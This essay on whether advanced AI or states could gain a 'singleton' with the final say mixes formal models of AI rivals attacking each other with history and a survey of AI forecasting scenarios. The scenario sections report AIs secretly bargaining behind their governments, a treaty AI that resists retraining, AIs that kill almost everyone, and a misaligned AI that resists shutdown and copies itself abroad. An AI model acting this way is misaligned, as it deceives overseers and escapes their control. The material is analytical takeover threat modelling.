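The probabilities of the four certain wins add up to 0.92. In the other two cases, the attack time is the longest of the three, but it may still be shorter than the lag and the defence combined, as it was with 100, 51 and 50. So 0.92 is a lower bound on the probability that one AI wins. This bound depends entirely on what the imaginary person believes, and someone who expected slow attacks, quick defences and a short lag would get a much lower one.

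The other method treats each time as a normally distributed quantity, with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two cases:

| | Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | About 1 |
| Slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

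These results depend on the leader's margin, which is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time. With a long lag, the margin averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57. If the times vary independently, its standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 1² + 1², or about 3.3. A margin below zero would be more than 17 standard deviations below average, so the leader is practically certain to win. With a slow attack, the margin averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The leader then wins only if the margin is about 2.75 standard deviations or more above average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

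Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue from computer security that attacks will be quicker than defences. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side has time to find one at random, the defender has only a 1 percent chance of fixing the one the attacker finds. If the defender can find 95 flaws, that chance rises to 95 percent, so a large enough investment in defence may reverse the advantage.

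#### When the AIs can choose

In a later version of the model, each AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so an AI that could win might still decide not to attack.

Suppose the leader values a victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. With a 0.92 chance of winning, attacking is worth 92 on average, so the leader attacks. If its rivals would punish a failed attack severely enough to make its value −500, attacking is worth only 52 on average (0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 500), and the leader prefers peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that, without a substantial penalty for failure, the leader will almost always attack and the follower will almost always defend.

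They think letting the leader defend and the follower attack makes little difference. The follower's attack would succeed only if the lag plus the attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader might strike first anyway.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AI might know that one side has a six-month lead but think itself equally likely to be ahead or behind. In this example, attacks take four months and defences three. If the AI is ahead, its attack will succeed, because 4 is less than 6 + 3. If it is behind, its attack would take 6 + 4 = 10 months, and the other side needs only three to defend itself. Its chance of victory is therefore at best one half. With the original values, where failure is worth 0, attacking is worth at most 50 and peace is worth 60. The AI's rival might also attack first, which gives the AI a further reason to spend its time on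 defence.

Additional rivals make a single winner less likely too, because the leader has to beat every one of them in time. If the leader has a 0.92 chance against each rival and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 0.66 with five rivals and about 0.43 with ten. Attacking several targets may also take longer, because the attacker has to divide its resources. But if all the rivals run similar software, one flaw might expose them all, and extra rivals would add no protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect that AIs with different weaknesses would be harder for one attacker to defeat.

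#### What the timing model leaves out

Bargaining could change these results. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend leaving it out by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight if they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. They think both conditions would hold between AIs. The follower would gain nothing from concessions, because the leader would still profit from attacking it afterwards.

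In the 45/35/20 world, C could give something up in return for safety because B had an interest in stopping A. A world with only two AIs has no third AI with such an interest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, however, that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep an agreement, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

The model also leaves out people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say it is a poor fit for a conflict between AIs and humanity, which would probably look more like a conventional war. An AI that had disabled every other AI might still face governments with armies and hidden nuclear weapons. This outcome would count as unipolar in the model, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that superintelligent AIs will shape the future more or less exclusively. Without that assumption, it might be a world with one dominant power and several strong challengers.

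### Winning and governing

| | Votes | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader can act alone if | It reaches a quota set above half | It has more than half of the total | Its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence together |
| Others can stop it by | Withholding enough votes | Combining their forces | Finishing a defence in time |
| The model assumes that | Members obey the result | Strength adds up and the larger side wins | A finished defence always works and an unfinished one never does |

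Real thresholds would be less sharp than these. Economists who study conflict often use a function that converts each side's effort into a chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total effort. A state with 60 units of effort would then lose to a coalition with 40 in four wars out of ten, and a state with 51 would have little better than even odds against a coalition with 49. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that such a function could be added to their model. How the leader grows would then matter, as it does in Bostrom's example of two AI projects six months apart, because pulling further ahead would improve its odds.

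Even a certain victory would not show that the winner could govern. Orbital weapons alone, for example, would not let their owner collect taxes. The resource model gives a conqueror all 100 units, which would be realistic only if people in the conquered countries worked just as well for their new ruler. The timing model ends earlier, when one AI disables the other.

The models are more useful for ruling out a singleton than for confirming one, because a leader that a rival can reliably block lacks the final say. Reaching the threshold for winning is therefore closer to a necessary condition for a singleton than a sufficient one.

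Formal models are least helpful with cooperation. In the timing model, every outcome in which the leader fails to eliminate its rival counts as multipolar. This includes two AIs that finish their defences and then ignore each other, two that merge their utility functions, and two that jointly build an enforcer neither can resist. Either of the last two cases could be a singleton on Bostrom's definition, so a high probability of a "multipolar" outcome in this model is not evidence against a cooperative singleton.

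Ray argues that the ability to make binding agreements does not guarantee that parties will unite. In his account, negotiations may leave them in opposed coalitions even when everyone knows the relevant facts, and they then lose gains that wider cooperation could have brought.

The voting and resource models can represent a union, but only if the modeller decides in advance who counts as a single player. In the 45/35/20 world, A is the strongest of three separate states. If the modeller counts B and C as one federation, they have 55 units and can defeat A. To choose between the two versions, the modeller has to know whether B and C would stay together if one of them wanted to leave.

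## Historical cases: American primacy and unions of states

Historical cases can be used to test some of the assumptions in formal models, although no case covers the whole world. The United States after 1991 is the best example of a dominant power that still had to deal with others. The American states before the Civil War and the members of the European Union are examples of separate powers that tried to act as one. They are useful to compare because they handled taxes, armies and the departure of members very differently.

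### The American lead after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Kenneth Waltz and other balance-of-power theorists expected the American lead to be brief. They reasoned that no state can be sure how a much stronger one will use its strength in twenty years, whatever its leaders promise now. Other states therefore arm themselves or form alliances until the strongest state can no longer act as it likes. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany both lost to coalitions of this kind.

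Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the American lead would last because it had passed a threshold beyond which other states would lose too much by balancing against it. In his view, a state that began to arm against the United States would provoke its hostility long before it could match American power, and alliances are slow and unreliable substitutes for a state's own strength. Past coalitions had also formed against land powers in the middle of Europe, whose neighbours feared invasion, whereas oceans separate the United States from the other major powers. Wohlforth concluded that the system was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. (Throughout this debate, "unipolar" has its international-relations sense, except where noted.)

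Ikenberry and colleagues, including Wohlforth, later published figures showing the size of the American lead. In 2006 the United States produced 46 percent of the combined output of the seven major powers and accounted for 66 percent of their military spending. In 2004 it spent more than six times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. It could easily afford its military, which it spent about 4 percent of national output on in 2006, compared with an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970.

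These figures are a good test of the resource model's threshold of half of all resources. The United States had just under half of the major powers' combined output and well over half of their military spending. It still could not have conquered the other six, because four of them had nuclear weapons and American forces would have had to fight most of them across an ocean.

No coalition formed against the United States, however. Layne, who in 1993 had made the same forecast as Waltz, admitted in 2006 that it had been wrong, though he still thought the reasoning was sound. He gave three explanations: the other major powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it; Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had problems at home; and it is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

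*Sell Unipolarity?* (Legro 2011), a critical review of research on unipolarity, reports another explanation, Stephen Walt's view that other states held back because the United States was not trying to conquer large territories. If Walt is right, the American lead lasted partly because the United States didn't try to turn it into control. An attempt to become a singleton might have produced the coalition that Waltz expected.

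The lack of a coalition against the strongest state is poor evidence that this state controls the others. A government can decide that a hostile alliance isn't worth the money and still refuse the strongest state's orders.

### A superpower with a veto

Writing in Foreign Affairs in 1999, Samuel Huntington argued that "unipolar" was the wrong word for American primacy. He reserved it for a system in which one superpower can settle important international issues alone and no combination of other states can stop it. This is much closer to a singleton than what Wohlforth meant by the word. Huntington thought Rome had approached such a system for several centuries in the classical world, and China at times in East Asia.

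He called the world of the late 1990s "uni-multipolar". The superpower could veto action by combinations of other states on key issues, but it needed some of the major powers to act with it to settle an issue. This is the position of the veto player with 50 votes in the weighted voting game. The Hedgehog Review's *America in the World* gives a slightly more cautious version, in which the superpower is "usually" able to veto such action.

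Huntington had practical reasons for this view. Sanctions work only if other countries join in, and by 1999 fewer of them did. Air strikes were cheap but achieved little by themselves. Larger interventions had to include allied troops, cause no American deaths, and win approval from a body such as the United Nations, where Russia, China or France could veto them. In a 1997 poll, only 13 percent of Americans wanted their country to have a preeminent role in the world, while 74 percent wanted it to share power.

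The last of these obstacles was domestic. A president can't use the army to gain control that voters won't pay for, so in practice the United States lacked that control. But unlike Russia's nuclear arsenal, this obstacle could have disappeared if American voters had changed their minds, even if other countries had stayed just as strong.

Huntington also explained why the major powers had not combined against a superpower they resented. The United States could reward cooperation with aid, weapons and access to its market. Smaller states often wanted American help against the strongest country in their own region, as Ukraine did against Russia.

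Monteiro kept the word "unipolar" but agreed that American preponderance was incomplete, which is why he described the system as anarchic. His count of wars is good evidence that the preponderance was incomplete. The United States was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. None of its opponents was a major power by his definition, yet all defied the United States until it attacked, and some continued to do so afterwards.

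### Iraq and North Korea

A dominant power that fails to get its way may have been too weak, or it may have decided the matter wasn't worth the effort. Monteiro similarly distinguishes the distribution of power from the strongest state's strategy, which may be to defend the existing order, try to change it or ignore it. Two episodes show how hard it can be to tell weakness from choice.

In December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. According to Huntington, no Arab government endorsed the strikes, and Saudi Arabia refused to let the United States use the fighter planes it had based there. The strikes went ahead anyway, but the inspectors did not return for almost four years.

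When the United States did not make Iraq comply in 1998, it was mostly holding back by choice. In 2003 it invaded despite the objections of France, Germany and Russia, and overthrew the Iraqi government in about three weeks. The balance of forces had not changed enough in five years to explain the difference, but the attacks of September 2001 had made the American government willing to spend and risk far more.

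During the occupation, American forces tried for years to suppress an insurgency but could not, which Layne gives as an example of the limits of hegemony. This limit was one of ability rather than restraint, since the United States could remove a government but had great difficulty governing the country afterwards.

North Korea is a harder case. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, where it believed North Korea was preparing to make plutonium for weapons. North Korea had a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul. Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* reports a military estimate that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days. The administration negotiated instead, and North Korea froze the complex in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The agreement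 broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The United States would almost certainly have remained the strongest state after such a war, so this case falls between need and convenience. The world isn't multipolar just because one small state can make one decision that damaging.

Russia and China are better evidence, because a war with either could threaten the United States itself. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent weapons and money but refused to send troops or keep Russian aircraft out of Ukrainian airspace. President Biden explained that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Whether a large state may take its neighbour's territory by force is one of the most important matters in world politics, and the strongest power limited its response because a rival could destroy its cities.

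### Brooks and Wohlforth against their critics

China's growth has reopened the argument about American strength. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) concede that the United States is less dominant than in the 1990s but argue that it is still far ahead, which they call "partial unipolarity". They compared the two countries' stocks of thirteen kinds of military system that allow a state to operate worldwide in the air, at sea and in space, such as nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of the thirteen and more than a third in only two. They also found that other countries paid about $125 billion a year to use American intellectual property and less than $12 billion to use China's.

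Shifrinson (2023) replied in a published exchange, *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, that a state has never needed to equal the leading state to count as a pole. He also noted that, despite a defence budget approaching $1 trillion, American officials and experts said the country could not meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and that they were trying to enlist India and Japan against China. He thought they would not need to do this in a world that Washington dominated alone.

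Brooks and Wohlforth answered that he had set a very low standard for other countries and an impossibly high one for the United States. They argued that if a pole only has to influence the calculations of leading states and fight well, then Ukraine, Iran and North Korea are all poles. The Cold War would not have been bipolar either, and the world would always count as multipolar, so the term would explain nothing. They had made a similar complaint two decades earlier. Krauthammer, in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, reports their objection that people who denied American unipolarity held the country to a standard fit only for "divinity", expecting it to achieve all its goals everywhere by itself.

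Lind (2024) tried to set a threshold for great-power status by looking at states that scholars already agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output. The Soviet Union had about 44 percent of American output at its peak, and its rivalry with the United States absorbed much of America's military and diplomatic energy for decades. China compares better with the United States on most measures than the Soviet Union did, so Lind calls the world bipolar. She does not count Japan and Germany as great powers, because they have the economies but not the armed forces, or India and Russia, because their military spending is far below her threshold.

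Drezner, another political scientist, also describes the world as bipolar, with an American pole much stronger than the Chinese one. However, the Munich Security Conference found in its 2025 report that scholars disagreed on whether the world was unipolar, bipolar, multipolar or without poles. In its survey of the public in about twelve large countries, about a third of respondents thought the United States was still the dominant superpower, another third thought it shared that position with China, and about a quarter thought other powers also had strong, independent influence.

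This disagreement has limited bearing on whether the United States is a singleton, because even the scholars who rate American power most highly don't claim that it has the final say. Brooks and Wohlforth defend the claim that the world is unipolar by arguing that unipolarity never required the United States to run the world. They accept Shifrinson's summary of the constraints the United States faces and dispute only what to call a state in that position.

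The standard they dismiss as absurd for a pole is closer to Bostrom's standard for a singleton, though he doesn't require omnipotence. A singleton might fail to cure a disease or make its citizens happy and still have the final say.

### Strength in one field and weakness in another

A state may be strong in one field and dependent in another, which an overall ranking can hide. Michael Mastanduno, whose work Legro summarises, argued that American dominance in security no longer gave the United States effective leverage over the world economy. He thought the world economy had been more unipolar during the Cold War, when America's allies depended on its protection and market, than after 1991.

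In *Redesigning International Order for a G-Minus World*, Quah (2026) thinks that every group of countries that might lead the world lacks something essential, since strength in one field no longer converts easily into authority in another. He writes that the United States still leads in several fields but depends on production networks it does not control. China is central to manufacturing but lacks the alliances and financial trust to support a worldwide order. The European Union can set standards but cannot protect the system it regulates.

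Rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles, are an example of such dependence. China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on their export, and American naval power was of no use in the dispute. Within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States lowered some of its tariffs.

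Quah's other examples are relevant to Huntington's claim that the superpower has a veto. In 2017 the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. The remaining eleven kept most of the rules, brought a revised agreement into force and later admitted Britain. The United States also blocked new appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, which by the end of 2019 had too few judges to hear cases. Some members set up a substitute, and more than 60 now take part.

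The United States could therefore disable a common institution, but it could not stop other countries from building a smaller one among themselves. This veto is weaker than the one Huntington described. The veto may be stronger in other fields, because trade is easier than most things to reorganise without the United States. Nobody has found a replacement for the dollar, and the Munich Security Conference puts the American share of world defence spending at almost 40 percent, more than twice China's.

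The American case is a fairly clear example of dominance without a singleton. The United States, the strongest state of modern times, could overthrow weak governments and disrupt some of the projects of strong ones, but it could not make nuclear-armed states disarm. It could have gained more control if it had been willing to make greater sacrifices, but not control over everyone, because Russia and probably China could have responded to a determined attempt by doing enormous damage to the United States.

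### Thirteen states that would not pay

In the 1780s, the United States was itself a group of governments that could not make one another pay. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in 1781 and allowed Congress to declare war, make treaties and decide how much money the common defence required, but not to tax anyone. Congress sent each state a bill, called a requisition, and relied on the state's legislature to raise the money.

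In *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2001), the political scientist Keith Dougherty calculated that the states paid about 40 percent of the money Congress requisitioned from 1782 to 1789. During the war against Britain, they supplied about 53 percent of the soldiers it asked for. Payment nearly stopped towards the end. According to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, a requisition of $3.8 million in 1786 brought in $663.

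Each state had a good reason to pay late or not at all. A state that owed a tenth of the bill would save its whole share by refusing to pay, while the common army would shrink by only a tenth. Dougherty found that states contributed more when they expected a local benefit, for example because enemy troops were nearby.

Congress tried to get an income of its own in 1781 by proposing a 5 percent duty on imports. Every state had to agree, and Rhode Island refused. A later version failed when New York would not accept Congress's terms. Congress also had almost no army, having cut it to 80 men in 1784. When farmers rebelled in Massachusetts two years later, wealthy Bostonians lent the money for the state militia that defeated them.

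The Articles described the union as perpetual and had no exit clause, but states left it anyway. The new Constitution took effect in 1788 once nine states ratified it, although the Articles required all thirteen to approve any change. Rhode Island stayed outside until May 1790. It joined shortly after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it, so by then the other states could put real pressure on a small one.

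### Neither anarchy nor hierarchy

Under the Constitution, the federal government could tax people directly. Its officers collected customs duties from merchants at the ports, and these duties supplied most of its revenue until the Civil War. A state legislature that disliked a federal policy could no longer cut off its funding by doing nothing, and would instead have to stop federal officers from doing their jobs.

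The states could not keep regular troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, but they kept their militias, which were far larger than the federal army. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Daniel Deudney calls this arrangement the "Philadelphian system", after the city where the Constitution was written. In his account, the union between about 1787 and 1861 was neither an anarchy of independent states nor a hierarchy with a ruler on top. Its founders wanted to prevent the states from fighting one another, as European states did, and the central government from becoming despotic, so they left most of the weapons with citizens and states. Deudney later coined the word "negarchy" for orders like this, in which the members and the centre restrain each other.

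The early union closely resembled the imaginary federation with a good treasury and a weak army, and nobody knew what would happen if a state used force against the union.

South Carolina came close to armed conflict with the federal government over tariffs. Its politicians objected to high federal tariffs, which raised the price of manufactured goods and, they believed, hurt cotton exports. In November 1832 a state convention declared the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void in South Carolina from the following February, and threatened to leave the union if the federal government used force. The state enlisted about 25,000 volunteers, while the entire United States Army had around 6,000 men.

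President Andrew Jackson answered that no state could annul a federal law and that disunion by armed force was treason. Congress then passed two laws on the same day in March 1833. The Force Bill let the president use troops to collect the duties and move customs houses to places the state could not easily reach. The other law reduced the tariffs in stages over nine years. South Carolina withdrew its nullification of the tariffs, then declared the Force Bill void.

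Both sides claimed victory, with some justification. South Carolina had reopened the terms of the union by threatening it, a sign of bargaining between separate powers. But Congress lowered the tariff by its ordinary procedure and did not concede that a state could cancel a law. No other state had joined South Carolina, which left it in a weak position even though it had four times as many soldiers as the federal government's regular army.

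In 1860 and 1861, eleven states left the Union. Four of them did so only after President Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen to put down the rebellion, and Kentucky and Missouri refused to send any. The regular army had only about 16,000 men, so Lincoln had to rely on the remaining states for most of his first troops. The war lasted four years and killed at least 620,000 soldiers. Afterwards, no state could expect to leave against the wishes of the rest, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that no state had ever had the right to leave on its own.

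The court's ruling was clearer than the history behind it. Before 1861, capable lawyers disagreed about whether a state could leave, and the Constitution had no explicit rule on the question. The northern states settled the matter because they were able to force the others back and willing to bear the losses. If northern voters, many of them tired of the war, had given up in 1864, historians might now describe the early union as a treaty among states that could leave whenever they were ready to fight.

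### The European Union

The members of the European Union, taken together, look like a great power. Anne-Marie Slaughter, in the same exchange as Shifrinson, gave the Union's output as $17.8 trillion, compared with $19.4 trillion for China and $26.9 trillion for the United States. Its members' combined military spending was also close to China's. She objected that Brooks and Wohlforth write as if the Union did not exist, though it has a currency, makes laws and sends diplomats abroad. She called it a "networked union", whose members act together in some ways and separately in others.

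Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the European Union is a major force in trade and regulation but not a pole. To become one, it would need a unified defence under a body that could act quickly and decisively, but its members have not been willing to give up that much sovereignty. They wrote that real poles can mobilise their resources "at all times to act in all areas".

The European Union's income resembles requisitions more than federal taxes. Most of it comes from contributions that each government makes based on national income. The Union also receives customs duties, but national authorities collect them and keep a quarter as a collection fee. Every member must approve the limits on the Union's revenue. In recent years, its regular budget has been roughly 1 percent of its members' combined income.

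The main difference from the early United States is that European governments could withhold most of the European Union's budget, though they almost never do. The budget's small size matters less, since the early federal government also spent only about 2 percent of national output in peacetime. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, refused to pay an extra bill of €2.1 billion by the deadline, but his government paid the following year after a dispute about the terms. The American states of the 1780s paid less than half of what they owed under a rule that looks much the same on paper. Contributions that nobody can compel may still be reliable if the members value what they get in return.

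The European Union has more power through its law than through its budget. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law takes priority over national law, and national courts apply European law every day. When Poland disobeyed the court's order about the discipline of Polish judges in 2021, the court fined it €1 million a day. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission, the Union's executive, deducted the fines from the funds it owed Poland.

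That method works best on members that receive more than they pay in. In 2020 the German Constitutional Court ruled that a European judgment about the central bank's bond purchases was not binding in Germany. The Commission opened a case against Germany and dropped it the next year after the German government promised to respect European law. Germany is the largest contributor to the budget, so if the Commission withheld money from it, the Commission would risk losing far more than it withheld.

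The Union can put severe pressure on a weak member. In July 2015, Greek voters decided by 61 percent to 39 to reject the loan terms offered by their European creditors. Greek banks were closed at the time and depended on emergency credit that the European Central Bank had capped. About a week later, the Greek government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Greece could still have left the Union, but its government thought leaving would be ruinous.

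The European Union has no army to send against a member, since national governments command the troops. Most foreign policy decisions require unanimity, so Hungary alone was able to delay €50 billion in aid to Ukraine for several weeks from December 2023.

Any member also has the right to leave under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. Its membership ends two years after it gives notice unless the parties agree on another date. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. It had to settle its debts to the Union and accept special arrangements for Northern Ireland to get the agreement it wanted, but nobody proposed using force to keep it in.

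| Union | Who taxed? | Who held most of the force? | Who could leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American states under the Articles, 1781–88 | The states | The states | Any state, in practice |
| United States before 1861 | The states and the federal government | State militias | Disputed |
| United States after 1865 | The states and the federal government | The federal government, if it mobilised | No state |
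| European Union | National governments, which pass some of the money on | National governments | Any member, after giving notice |

The European Union is still a union of separate powers by the tests of exit and enforcement, because a strong member could leave or defy it. Its members cooperate far more closely than the American states did in the 1780s, and its courts and common market have much more authority over daily life than the Congress of that time had. The United States after 1865 passed both tests for a singleton within its own borders, but it took a war to settle the question after more than seventy years of uncertainty.

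### Outside powers and small numbers

Outside powers affected all of these unions. Fear of Britain and Spain helped persuade the American states to accept a stronger government. During the Civil War, the Confederacy hoped that Britain and France would recognise it and break the northern blockade, which might have made its secession permanent. The European Union developed under American military protection, and Drezner doubts that it is a great power partly because it still relies on that protection.

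A union of the whole world would have no outsiders, so its members would lack a common enemy to hold them together. The early American union suggests that having such an enemy matters. But a member that wanted to leave would also have no foreign power to turn to for weapons or trade. The first effect would make the union less stable and the second would make it more stable, and no historical union can show which is stronger.

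There are also very few cases. The only unipolar system, in the international-relations sense, that scholars have studied closely has lasted a few decades at most, and they still disagree about whether it has ended, largely because they use different measures. Counting aircraft carriers gives one superpower, while Lind's thresholds for output and military spending give two. Neither measure reveals much about whether a state has rare earths or a few hidden warheads, though either asset may be enough to make the strongest state negotiate.

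Unions of states are more numerous, but they can surprise even close observers. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede. For most of the country's history few people took this right seriously, because Moscow controlled the army, the police and the only legal party. An analyst in 1985 would have had good reason to say that no republic could leave. In August 1991 some of the country's leaders tried to hold it together by force, but parts of the army refused to fight for them. By the end of the year all fifteen republics were independent.

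## How scenarios of advanced AI classify their outcomes

Some writers on advanced AI have described worlds without historical precedent, such as one in which a machine enforces a treaty on every great power. These thought experiments show what the writers mean by "unipolar" and "multipolar", and readers can check those labels against Bostrom's definition.

### Seven stories and three labels

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the idea that AI will shift military and political power too quickly for the present balance to last. Its author expects one of three stable outcomes:

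- **Unipolar:** one nation gets a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of the future.
- **Multipolar:** no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of the 21st century.
- **Existential catastrophe:** humanity dies out or loses its power, usually to an AI.

Two of the post's seven stories are unipolar. In one, a nuclear-armed state secretly builds a superintelligence and can then make any demand of other countries. In the other, rivals discover the project, but the leading state calms them with token concessions and uses the extra months to gain its advantage. Bostrom would presumably call both results singletons, since no other government could refuse the leader.

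Four stories are multipolar. In one, the nuclear-armed states agree to move all frontier AI development into one data centre complex, where they eventually build a superintelligence that tries to please all their governments. In another, they catch one state cheating and force it to join such a project. In another, a state that already has the advantage gives it up. In the last of the four, rivals of similar strength sabotage one another's projects until they sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. In the seventh story, a state rushes, cuts corners on safety and loses control of a superintelligence, which kills or disempowers everyone.

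The author also gives the leading project a two-thirds chance of trying for a unipolar outcome and each such attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a unipolar outcome has a probability of 2/3 × 1/4, or about 17 percent. The project tries for a multipolar outcome in the remaining third of cases, and three in four of those attempts avoid catastrophe, which gives 25 percent. That leaves about 58 percent for catastrophe, most of it from failed attempts at a unipolar outcome.

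These figures are one person's judgement, and they depend heavily on the first guess. If the two kinds of attempt were equally likely, the same method would give 12.5 percent for unipolar, 37.5 percent for multipolar and 50 percent for catastrophe. A commenter objected that the post seemed to assume AI would give some nation a decisive advantage before becoming a danger to everyone. The author replied that an AI takeover during the competition between nations was the most likely outcome.

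### One superintelligence with several owners

In the story of the joint data centre, nine nuclear-armed governments control one superintelligence, and their wishes and values shape the rest of history. The world's other governments, about 180, have no say. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies this outcome as multipolar because no single nation has an advantage over the rest. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, rather than by the number of nations, and this world may have only one such agency.

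The story leaves out what the machine does when its owners disagree. Suppose one government wants to ban a new weapon and another wants to build it. If the machine decides by a rule that all nine accepted at the start, and none of them can stop it, they have formed a cooperative singleton. If it acts only when all nine agree, each has a veto, and the complex is more like a council with the machine as its very capable staff.

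In the research note *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) use the opposite label for a similar project, which they say could become "a de facto world government" whether a single state or a coalition runs it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They reason that the first project to build it must decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board gets a decisive strategic advantage unless somebody stops it in time. The project could still give power back to other actors, but that would be its own choice.

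According to the note, a coalition might be even harder to stop than a single state because it would have more military power, could include every country that makes essential parts for AI chips, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. The note is tentative, and its argument depends on AI progress being very fast and concentrated in one project.

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving each member a fixed share of the votes, because if every person had one vote, a country could take over the project by multiplying its population, for example with digital citizens. They also want the first arrangement to expire after a set number of years, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it. The renegotiation is part of the common procedure, but a strong member might refuse the new terms. Whether the coalition was still a single agency would then depend on who commanded the AI after the deadline.

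### Treaty enforcers and a leader that disarms

In the treaty story, nations keep similar bargaining power and never centralise their AI research. The AI systems that enforce the treaty prevent any nation from ever taking over a large fraction of the others. To do that, they must be able to defeat the strongest nation, even if it has spent twenty years developing a weapon in secret.

This world is therefore probably a singleton, although many nations remain and none dominates. Having several enforcers doesn't change this if they all interpret the treaty the same way and act together. If each sided with its own government in a dispute over the treaty's meaning, the world would still be multipolar.

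The scenario in which the leader gives up its advantage is harder to classify. The leader uses its superintelligence to give all humans roughly equal input into shaping the future. Many governments don't want their citizens to have equal input, so the leader would first have to overrule them, as a singleton can. Whether the world remains a singleton after that depends on how people exercise their input. A world assembly that commanded the superintelligence would be a democratic singleton. If the leader instead gave every country its own superintelligence and the means to defend itself, the world would be multipolar.

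### How the AIs in *AI 2027* make peace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. They wrote the scenario as a forecast, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, and recommend neither of its two endings. The endings diverge in October 2027, when OpenBrain's overseers learn that its best AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

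In the race ending, they carry on. By 2029 the leading AIs of both countries are misaligned and deeply involved in their militaries. The AIs don't want to fight each other, so they propose a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both. People believe it will serve the United States and China, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. It "has no rival", and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

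In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds a trustworthy successor, Safer-4. China's AI is still misaligned and secretly offers to betray its government. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI will get the rest, including a few percent extra for letting Safer-4 overthrow the government in Beijing. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public peace treaty and this secret bargain. The White House knows about the bargain, but the Chinese government does not. After a bloodless coup in China, countries join a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control".

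Neither AI trusts the other, so their bargain can't rely on good faith. Consensus-1 upholds the treaty even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. A country that backs out halfway through the replacement has to fight the converted part of its own infrastructure as well as the other country.

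Suppose two countries each have 100 units of strength and have converted 30 percent of their chips. A country that backs out then has 70 units against the remaining 130. A stronger country has more time to change its mind. The slowdown ending gives OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If strength were proportional to computing power, the United States would start with 500 units against 100 and could still outmatch everyone else until it had converted 40 percent of its chips. On these assumptions, the treaty would bind the United States only from that point, months after the signing.

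*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that the deal in the race ending is implausible because the American AI is so much stronger. This objection is about what would happen. If it is right, the stronger AI might defeat the weaker one, and the result could still be a singleton, formed by conquest instead of agreement.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* matches the slowdown ending to its second unipolar story, in which one state pacifies its rivals and gains control. This describes what happens on Earth, but the United States can't take the Chinese AI's share of space because Consensus-1 would stop it. Bostrom's remark about space colonies applies here, so by his definition the best candidate for the highest decision-making agency is Consensus-1, which can enforce the allocation of territory against everyone.

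The slowdown ending also leaves open who rules the human part of this world. A committee of executives and officials controls the American AIs, and it might hand its power to Congress or use it to end democracy. The choice would matter a great deal to the people there, but they would remain under Consensus-1 in both cases.

### Three rivals and a weaker bargain

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of these assumptions. The misaligned AI resists shutdown, copies itself to other countries and allies with China's AI. Together they gain influence over many countries' weapons, but they would probably lose a war against the United States and its AI, which serves American interests.

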